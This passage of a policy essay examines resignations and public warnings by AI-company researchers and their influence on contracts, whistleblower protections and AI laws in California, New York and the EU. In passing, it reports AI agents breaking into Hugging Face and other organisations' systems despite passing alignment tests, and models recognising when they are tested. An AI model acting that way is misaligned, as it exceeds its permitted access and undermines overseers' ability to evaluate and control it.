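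The case is well documented because the old terms and their withdrawal both exist in writing, the letter came only six days after the first article, and the chief executive publicly admitted the fault. The one serious rival explanation is that OpenAI might have corrected its new contracts anyway. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had noticed the wording about a month earlier. But without the publicity, it would have had much less reason to write to everyone who had already left. Kokotajlo's refusal could not have brought about the withdrawal alone. Other former employees leaked the documents, a journalist checked them, and Leike's resignation that week had drawn attention to the company.

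The effect also reached Anthropic, a competitor. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that some of the company's exit agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

All this changed what former employees could say and made later warnings easier to give, including testimony to the Senate that September. It also made former employees' silence slightly more informative. It did not change any model or safety test, and it created no law.

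### A Right to Warn and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of them stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

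1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may voice such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

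OpenAI had granted most of the first request twelve days earlier. In response to the second, it cited its anonymous hotline, which was not a channel to an independent body. In October 2024, it published its policy on raising concerns.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide that the proper channels have failed and then release secrets. No frontier developer appears to have agreed to it, so an employee who leaks a safety problem still risks dismissal.

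In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting violations, and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct the reporting of a possible breach of securities law, including through a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers privately held companies, such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 in September 2023 over its separation agreements.

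OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements seems to have become public. Still, the complaint gave officials more they could act on than any of that year's resignation statements. It named an existing rule and an agency able to enforce it, and the agency could settle much of the matter by reading the contracts. Because the complaint relied on existing law, it could skip the first four of the five steps between a warning and enforcement, but it could not address the development of dangerous but legal systems.

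### Specific and general objections, from 2024 to early 2026

Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, the next two well-known critics to leave OpenAI, disclosed no wrongdoing. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team he had led, which advised on readiness for human-level AI. Adler left that autumn but did not explain until January 2025 that he feared the race to build advanced AI was a gamble. Later that year he asked OpenAI to publish regular figures on its users' mental-health problems. This request was more useful to a regulator, who could take it up without first deciding whether he was right about the race.

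Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, resigned in February 2026. His work included defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. His farewell letter said that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what the pressures were or what anyone had set aside. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter painfully devoid of specifics. Sharma planned to study poetry, so he was not promoting a new company. There is no public estimate of what he gave up by leaving, and no sign that Anthropic changed anything in response.

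Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in an essay for The New York Times, but OpenAI went ahead with the test. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would stay private from advertisers. But she feared that the need for revenue would later weaken those principles, as she thought had happened at Facebook.

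Hitzig's essay was more useful than Sharma's letter because it was more precise. A regulator could do almost nothing with Sharma's letter except invite him to explain it. Hitzig's essay revealed no secret and alleged no breach, but it identified a product, a practice and a set of promises. An American consumer protection agency can act against a company that breaks its public promises, so it could ask OpenAI how it selects advertisements and check the answer again a year later. Hitzig also proposed remedies, including independent control over users' data.

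Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI in March 2026, made a similarly specific objection. She thought the company had made its agreement with the Pentagon without deliberating enough over surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A congressional committee could check this by asking for the contract.

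According to Landymore, Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI after sending colleagues an internal message that accused the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's negative effects. Cunningham made no public farewell, but his complaint may be the most specific of the period. Drafts, emails and a list of unpublished studies could confirm or refute it.

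### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In September 2026 he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September, San Francisco time, though reports disagree about the day. Nolan gives Monday. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* both give Tuesday. The copy of the post in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) is dated Wednesday 9 September. X encodes the time of posting in the number it assigns to each post, and Coxon's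 corresponds to 12:04 a.m. Greenwich time on 9 September, which was 5:04 p.m. on 8 September in San Francisco.

He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and staff there had to stay for six before any shares vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had stayed about two more months, some of his shares would have vested, shortly before Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November. Nobody has published what they would have been worth, so it is not known how much he gave up. He also kept his stake in OpenAI. His case is weaker than Kokotajlo's in one respect, because Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned.

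Coxon's claim that neither company acts responsibly is an opinion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* quotes his forecast, from an interview with The Wall Street Journal, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". People can check this at the end of 2027, at least roughly. He also described daily life inside a developer, telling Mills that models recognise when someone is testing them and that colleagues had begun to speak of "crunchtime" and "endgame". The companies had already described models recognising tests in their own safety reports.

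Only an insider could have made his claim about what his colleagues believed. He wrote that people building AI earnestly thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He said many people at OpenAI, one of his two former employers, had not grasped how much was at stake. Those at Anthropic, the other, had grasped it but felt they had to get there first because they trusted nobody else to be responsible.

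He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about the corners it would have to cut as pressure grew. This concession makes him more believable, but it also means he reported no violation that a regulator could investigate. He wanted more coordination between developers, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he suggested even a temporary pause in improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

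### The colleagues who agreed with him

Anthropic did not immediately comment to the Associated Press or The Wall Street Journal, but two of its team leaders commented before midnight in San Francisco. Evan Hubinger answered Coxon's post within an hour and a half. He gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that developers believed their technology could cause extinction and that more senior employees were more concerned. According to TheWrap, he added that many staff desperately wanted to slow down.

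Named, current employees had now backed Coxon's account of private conversations, which had not happened on this scale after any earlier AI resignation. Hubinger did not confirm all of it. Coxon's warning covered the period to the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low and that he feared the superintelligence they might help to build. Marks's "next few years" is closer to Coxon's date, but he gave no probability.

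Marks also described the industry's tentative plan to develop AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. He wrote that present methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". A lawmaker who doesn't share his fears could still ask each developer whether it has a better plan and what evidence it would need before relying on this one. An anonymous survey of staff by rank could also settle his claim about seniority, if the companies allowed one.

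Hubinger and Marks took less of a risk than their words might suggest, because Amodei had warned of catastrophe many times himself. Their posts were still awkward for Anthropic. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that Hubinger's warning might complicate the company's stock market listing.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Zarkesh recounts that by the end of November Anthropic had also delayed its next large pretraining run and moved many researchers from capabilities to safety. Coxon wanted changes like these. But Anthropic had said shortly before he resigned that it would put safety first when safety and speed conflicted, and its models had broken into other organisations' systems that year. Either the break-ins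 or the July letter could explain the changes without him. His post may have affected their timing, but no published document from inside Anthropic confirms this, and the evidence for his influence is much weaker than it is in the case of OpenAI's contracts.

CBS News asked Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about Coxon's claims. A government spokesperson said the institute worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's newest model the week before. But Anthropic itself had disclosed in a blog post that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States. An official could act on that gap in access more easily than on anything in Coxon's posts.

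### Departures after Coxon

Several more researchers spoke out that autumn, but the dates only partly support the idea that Coxon started a wave of resignations.

| Researcher | Employer | Left | Spoke publicly | What the statement contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | About 22 August | 12 September | Opinion, with published incidents |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | Before 14 September | 14 September | Opinion, with published incidents |
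| David Robinson | OpenAI | By early October | Early October | Criticism of safety practices he had worked on |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Around late August | 26 November | Opinion, with an account of Anthropic's strategy |

Engels had left more than two weeks before Coxon resigned, and Zarkesh had probably left by then too. Coxon cannot have prompted Engels to leave, though he may have encouraged Engels to explain why he left. Because people may post about leaving some time after they go, a burst of farewell posts can make a company seem to be losing people faster than it is.

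Chughtai worked on alignment at Google DeepMind before moving to BlueDot Impact, a charity that trains people in AI safety. Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* quotes his view that AI capabilities are improving much faster than the understanding of alignment. As evidence, he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He said nothing about misconduct at Google, and the company did not immediately comment (Wu, 2026, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*). He thought that developers could still avoid disaster if they coordinated.

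DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Those offers make his sacrifice a little easier to gauge than Chughtai's, since METR probably pays less than either company would have. Neither departure is known to have changed anything at Google.

Robinson criticised procedures that he had helped to write, so a committee could ask him which failures OpenAI had found only after releasing a model. He is not known to have published internal documents, and OpenAI defended its practice and announced no change.

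Zarkesh writes more about how a company's policy shifts. At first, he writes, Anthropic was unsure whether it should work on capabilities at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and by the time he left, it considered a push towards self-improving AI desirable. He attributes two changes in its safety policies to competition. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an option under which it does not store business customers' exchanges. Ending the option would presumably have made misuse easier to detect. Both changes were already public, so readers can check them without relying on him, but the motive he gives is his interpretation.

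He revised the letter on 1 December, the day after Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. In it, he gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for such sacrifices and praises OpenAI for publishing how well its base models predict text. OpenAI released these figures voluntarily, and no departing researcher is known to have disclosed any of this kind.

### Turnover, publicity and the lack of new facts

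Some researchers would leave AI companies every year even if they saw no danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* lists three other people who left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma, all apparently to stay in or near the industry. But turnover does not explain the statements of people like Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth to be able to speak, nor those of Hubinger and Marks, who did not leave.

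Landymore suspects many departing researchers of advertising themselves, or the company they are about to start or join. PC Gamer quotes a joke that the AI safety resignation letter is now a literary genre. The suspicion fits some cases better than others. Leike joined a competitor that markets itself on safety, so a reader may reasonably discount his criticism of OpenAI a little. Chughtai and Engels joined non-profits whose work matters more if their warnings are right, which gives them a less lucrative interest. The suspicion seems to fit Sharma least, because he said he wanted to become invisible for a while.

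Coxon anticipated the charge that such warnings are marketing for the companies, and wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt". That denial is weak evidence, because a marketer would also make it. The shares he lost are stronger evidence. The content of his post is too, because a company seeking customers would be unlikely to want a former employee to call it irresponsible just before it sold shares to the public.

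The complaint that these statements contain no new facts is harder to answer. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the September warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore them, since the people giving them had seen models that the public had not. Confidentiality agreements partly excuse the lack of detail. OpenAI released its former staff from their promise not to criticise it, but not from their duty to protect its secrets, and a researcher who published internal test results could be sued.

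Hitzig and Kalinowski were specific without leaking anything, and Zarkesh cited public changes of policy to support his criticism. A researcher bound by confidentiality can still tell a committee which records to demand, what to ask an executive under oath, or which published promise to check, but most of the farewell posts did none of this.

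## Laws in the American states, New York City and the European Union

In September 2024, AI company employees asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign a California bill, SB 1047, before a known deadline. By naming a bill, an official and a deadline, they were more precise than most of the researchers who have resigned. Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53. New York, Illinois and the European Union now also have laws on advanced AI. Insiders' influence on these laws is easier to find in the wording of particular clauses than in the decision to pass them. In the clearest case of influence, the insider was a company asking for a weaker bill.

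### SB 1047 and the veto

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not.

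The advocacy groups that sponsored the bill included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the one-sentence extinction statement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was close to being an insider because he was an outside adviser to xAI. He had also co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. When critics said he might profit from compulsory audits, he announced that he would give up his shares in the company.

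There is unusually strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill's text. In July 2024 the company wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It objected to a proposed new state agency and to lawsuits against developers whose models had not yet harmed anyone. In mid-August Wiener accepted amendments that dropped the agency and restricted such lawsuits, and he said publicly that several of the changes came from Anthropic. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not ask him to sign it.

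The employees' letter came on 9 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, so it could affect only the governor's decision on whether to sign. More than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed the letter in a personal capacity. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so their current employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with their employers. For them, signing carried more personal risk than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, and was therefore stronger evidence of sincerity.

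OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules on national security risks. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left the company, criticised its position in a letter to Newsom in August. Opponents with no model of their own to protect included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, who called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. Another was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, who argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing the open models universities depend on, because developers could be blamed for how other people used them.

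Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

These reasons cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to the largest models. By waiting, he avoided the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement, which were also what the industry most disliked. Earlier in September he had told a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. The employees addressed none of this in their letter. They assured him that the tests were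 feasible, but he had not given infeasibility as a reason for his veto.

### What SB 53 kept

Along with the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other academics would advise him on rules for advanced AI. Their report appeared in June 2025. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* says that the report refers to the requests in *A Right to Warn*, the June 2024 letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, and that those staff influenced SB 53. AIWI supports AI whistleblowers and has an interest in showing that they succeed, so the order of events is worth checking.

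- February 2024: Wiener's first version of SB 1047 protects employees who report that a developer is breaking the bill's rules.
- June 2024: *A Right to Warn* complains that whistleblower laws cover only illegal acts.
- August 2024: The final SB 1047 also protects employees who report an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company has broken no law.
- February 2025: Wiener puts whistleblower protections into SB 53.
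- March 2025: The governor's experts publish a draft report, followed by the final version in June.
- July 2025: Wiener adds duties to publish safety information, citing the report.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.

The 2024 letter cannot have given Wiener the idea of protecting whistleblowers, since he had proposed it four months earlier. The experts' report cannot have done so either. The letter may explain why the protection was extended to dangers that break no law. The timing fits, and the change filled the gap that the signatories had described. But anyone following Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI over its exit agreements, which was in the news that spring, could also have noticed the gap. No known drafting note shows what prompted the change.

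SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employees do not have to show that the company broke a law. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. AIWI lists this shift in the burden of proof and the power of courts to order a company to stop retaliating among the law's strengths.

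The law grants much less than the 2024 signatories wanted.

| Request in 2024 | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | Bars agreements that stop covered staff from reporting to the authorities, but not those that stop them from criticising the company in public |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Makes large developers run an anonymous internal channel and brief their directors on it every quarter, with no independent body |
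| A culture in which staff may voice concerns publicly | Nothing |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other channels fail | Nothing |

It also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, might have qualified. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have, and in any case his post on X was not a report to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law still covers staff outside the definition, but it protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and most of the dangers are legal.

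The rest of SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Before the final vote, Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits that would have begun in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, days before it passed.

Wiener's persistence is the strongest alternative to insider influence as an explanation for SB 53. He had a vetoed bill, a governor who had promised to work on the subject and a report from the governor's own experts on what would be acceptable. He would probably have passed something like SB 53 without *A Right to Warn*. It is less certain that his bill would have protected people who report dangers that break no law, and that clause is the best candidate for a lasting effect of insiders' warnings on American law. A similar bill in Michigan, introduced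 in June 2025, would also forbid retaliation, but legislators have not passed it.

### New York, Illinois and California's laws on evaluators

Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and the legislature passed it that June. Employees did not organise a letter for it like the one for SB 1047, though Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google two years before, endorsed it. An early draft included whistleblower protections, the provision in which insiders had the most personal interest, but the sponsors removed them before the vote.

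Governor Kathy Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act further before signing it in December 2025. The legislature's version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fined developers up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In negotiations, Hochul got the ban removed and the maximum fines cut to $1 million and $3 million. She took most of the new text from California's SB 53, but New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and added an office to oversee developers. Technology companies had lobbied for changes, while a group of more than 150 parents had asked her to sign the original. President Trump had just ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version.

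The most visible cause of the RAISE Act's final wording is therefore California's SB 53. If insiders affected SB 53, they may also have indirectly affected New York's law, but that claim is weaker because it depends on an additional step.

Supporters of outside checks tried again in 2026 with the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would add independent verifiers to the state's safety rules for developers. The bill is dated 29 July, the day after the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because a bill on a new regulatory scheme takes more than a day to draft, approve and file.

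The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the state's legislators normally finish their spring session by the end of May. They would have voted before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared and before Coxon resigned, so none of these can explain the vote. Earlier warnings could have contributed, but we can't tell from the dates whether they did. Illinois also acted after California and New York, so imitation of those states is another plausible explanation.

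Newsom's office announced on 9 September 2026 that he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 813 as setting up a system for certifying independent evaluators of AI, and AB 1405 as setting up a register of AI auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney and Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had introduced the bills in February 2025, and the legislature had finished with both by the end of August 2026. Coxon posted his resignation the afternoon before the announcement, so it did not influence the bills' text or passage and at most made the signing more newsworthy.

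Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent oversight of AI, was the main force behind SB 813. Under the original bill, developers certified as safe by a private body would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. Critics thought this too generous to companies, and Lau and colleagues mention no such defence in their account of the signed law. Three days after the announcement, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, so California had begun building a system for approving evaluators before the best-known insider proposal to use them.

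Governors signed other AI laws that autumn with even less connection to insiders' warnings. On 28 October, during her re-election campaign, Hochul approved a ban on a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, such as claiming to be a real person or encouraging secrecy. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) mentions growing warnings of existential risk as background, but the law concerns a harm that parents can already see. Eight states had sued OpenAI earlier that month, saying its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. As in the Facebook case, attorneys general could use existing consumer protection laws.

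On 20 November 2026 New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that answers might be wrong, although it had passed almost unanimously. In 2024 Meta's AI had generated false sexual harassment allegations against several New York lawmakers, and two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kirsten Gonzalez, then wrote the bill. ChatGPT already displayed such a warning. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against the bill, as did Netflix. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), Hochul objected that it took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and might violate free speech by covering artistic content.

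These sponsors had a personal grievance, an inexpensive remedy and nearly every vote in the legislature, but the governor still vetoed their bill. SB 1047 had also been vetoed two years earlier. An insider who wants a state law has good reason to find out early what the governor will accept, because a letter that arrives after the legislature has voted is too late to change the clauses the governor dislikes.

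### The New York City hearing

On 25 September 2026, 17 days after Coxon's post, Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, presented a package of AI bills. The council invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to a hearing on 5 October, the first before all 51 council members since 2022. Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that none of the five was expected to come.

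The companies sent less senior people. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned them that the council could subpoena them to testify. Meta had agreed earlier. The council did subpoena SpaceXAI, which had not answered its requests. Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) reported that morning that the company had responded to the subpoena, but that Menin's spokesperson did not expect it to send anyone.

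Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can help even a willing witness, because a legal order to testify generally overrides a confidentiality agreement.

*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports what they said. Coxon thought people would more likely than not lose control of AI on the present path. He also told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff "do not check it that carefully anymore". Kokotajlo argued that developers are poor at noticing when an AI system has the wrong aims and will get worse at it. His example was the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He said the agents had earned reasonable scores on alignment tests beforehand and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done.

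Turner gave the council the most to check. He had left Google DeepMind in June over its agreement with the Pentagon, which he said contained no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, 25 pages of suggested contract language and oversight measures. By his account, Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who never finished evaluating them, and Google signed in the meantime. The council could ask for the 25 pages and question both executives. It had no way to verify Turner's estimate that the chance of an AI takeover was roughly one in three.

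Menin gave insiders much of the credit. "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI," she said in a statement that Chen quotes. But a sponsor has good reason to praise her witnesses, and there are signs that she would have acted without them. A New York City Council (2025) announcement shows that she was already promoting her bill on standards for the city's own use of AI in November 2025, before she became Speaker. She told Gioino that cities should act when the federal government fails to, an argument she had taught in a course at Columbia University. A series of break-ins by AI agents, some involving federal websites, had also given the council a reason to act apart from any testimony.

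At least two of the ten bills on the council's October agenda are older than Coxon's warning. The council numbers its bills in order of introduction, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) records a bill of 20 May 2026 that would create a city office to handle complaints about AI. The ten on the agenda were numbers 161, 504 and 2599 to 2606, so the first two must date from before late May. The other eight could be a response to Coxon, to the break-ins or to both, and the council could have assembled them in 17 days if it already had drafts.

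Coxon told the council that "maybe we need some kind of slowdown on the frontier", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. The package does not include a slowdown. Its lead bill would forbid anyone to market, sell or deploy an AI system in the city unless an outside body had validated it and a human operator could shut it down. That might make a developer more careful about what it sells in New York, but it would not stop the developer from training a more capable model elsewhere.

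### Paying people to report AI companies

Two of the bills deal with people who report wrongdoing. One would extend the city's whistleblower protections to employees and some contractors who report AI-related conduct that they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety. The other would pay for information. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* reports that anyone could file a complaint and receive 25 per cent of whatever the city recovered as a result, although news reports mostly describe the payment as a reward for whistleblowers.

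Dyck, Morse and Zingales linked the higher rate at which health care employees expose fraud to financial rewards, which gives the idea some support. Those rewards came out of very large settlements, however. The lead New York bill sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, so a quarter share would pay $6,250. The city would have to collect the maximum for 272 violations before the reward matched the equity, about $1.7 million, that a researcher in Kokotajlo's position would put at risk. The city might count each sale of an unapproved system as a separate violation, which could make the reward much larger. Otherwise the payment would mainly attract people with little to lose, such as customers and competitors' staff.

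The reward also depends on a violation, such as a company skipping a required validation, so it would not encourage a researcher to report a validated model that they think is dangerous.

*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) sets out the position of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The Chamber opposed the reward, along with a bill that would let people sue developers, arguing that both could encourage speculative lawsuits without making AI safer. But it supported protecting employees and contractors who report real safety concerns in good faith. It also suggested that the RAISE Act might make the city's bills unnecessary. If the council has to trim the package, it seems more likely to keep the protection than the reward.

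EPIC (2026), a privacy group, also opposed the package's emphasis and sent a lawyer to the hearing to urge the council to address the AI harms already affecting New Yorkers. Timnit Gebru and others had made the same complaint about the pause letter in 2023.

The council does not appear to have voted on any of the ten bills by early December. It had been busy with other bills. In November it voted 44 to 5 to pass Menin's ban on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to charge customers different prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. On 3 December it passed six bills on electric bicycles, and CBS News' *NYC Council passes 6 e-bike safety bills* (2026) reports that 17 more were due in January. Menin can evidently get a technology bill passed when she makes it a priority. Two months is a short time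 for a package this contentious, so the delay is only weak evidence that the council has lost interest.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by use. It set strict rules for systems that screen job applicants, for example, but had no category for a general model that could do that among many other tasks. National governments had begun to fill that gap before the pause letter appeared, so the letter cannot have introduced the idea of regulating general models. The European Parliament, however, was still working out its own position when the letter came out.

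In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted the rules for foundation models that 12 of its members had promised in their reply to the letter. That reply is the best evidence that the letter mattered, but hundreds of millions of people had heard of ChatGPT by then, and the members may have acted for that reason. The Future of Life Institute had also lobbied in Brussels for rules on general-purpose systems before it called for a pause, and its meetings with officials may have had more effect than the letter.

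The rules were nearly dropped in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with voluntary codes to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. Under the compromise negotiators reached that December, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk.

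The pause letter's lesser requests make a fair checklist.

| Request in March 2023 | Position in the EU |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause | Never adopted |
| A dedicated regulator | The Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models |
| Tracking of large amounts of computing power | Developers must notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold |
| Watermarks for synthetic media | The Act requires machine-readable marking |
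| Liability for harm caused by AI | The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it |

Three matches out of five are weak evidence of the letter's influence, because all of these ideas were in circulation before it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used a computing threshold, so even that detail could have had another source. The letter probably helped persuade members of the Parliament to take general-purpose models seriously in the spring of 2023, but there is no evidence that it was decisive in December, when the rules were most at risk.

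Company leaders who warned about AI still resisted the details of laws to regulate it. In late May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark two days later. The extinction statement, which he signed, appeared the following week. An official who heard both could reasonably conclude that he wanted governments to worry about AI but not to adopt this law.

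Yoshua Bengio, an academic rather than an insider, signed the 2023 letters and was one of the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The code, published in July 2025, explains in detail how developers can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

### Protection for whistleblowers in Europe

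Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their reports are true. Companies may not dismiss, demote or sue them for reporting. The directive also protects contractors and former employees. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

European law comes closer than California's, or any other American law on AI, to the most ambitious request in *A Right to Warn*. The directive protects a person who goes public if she first reported to the authorities and they did not act in time, usually within three months. She can go public straight away if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. A necessary disclosure is lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

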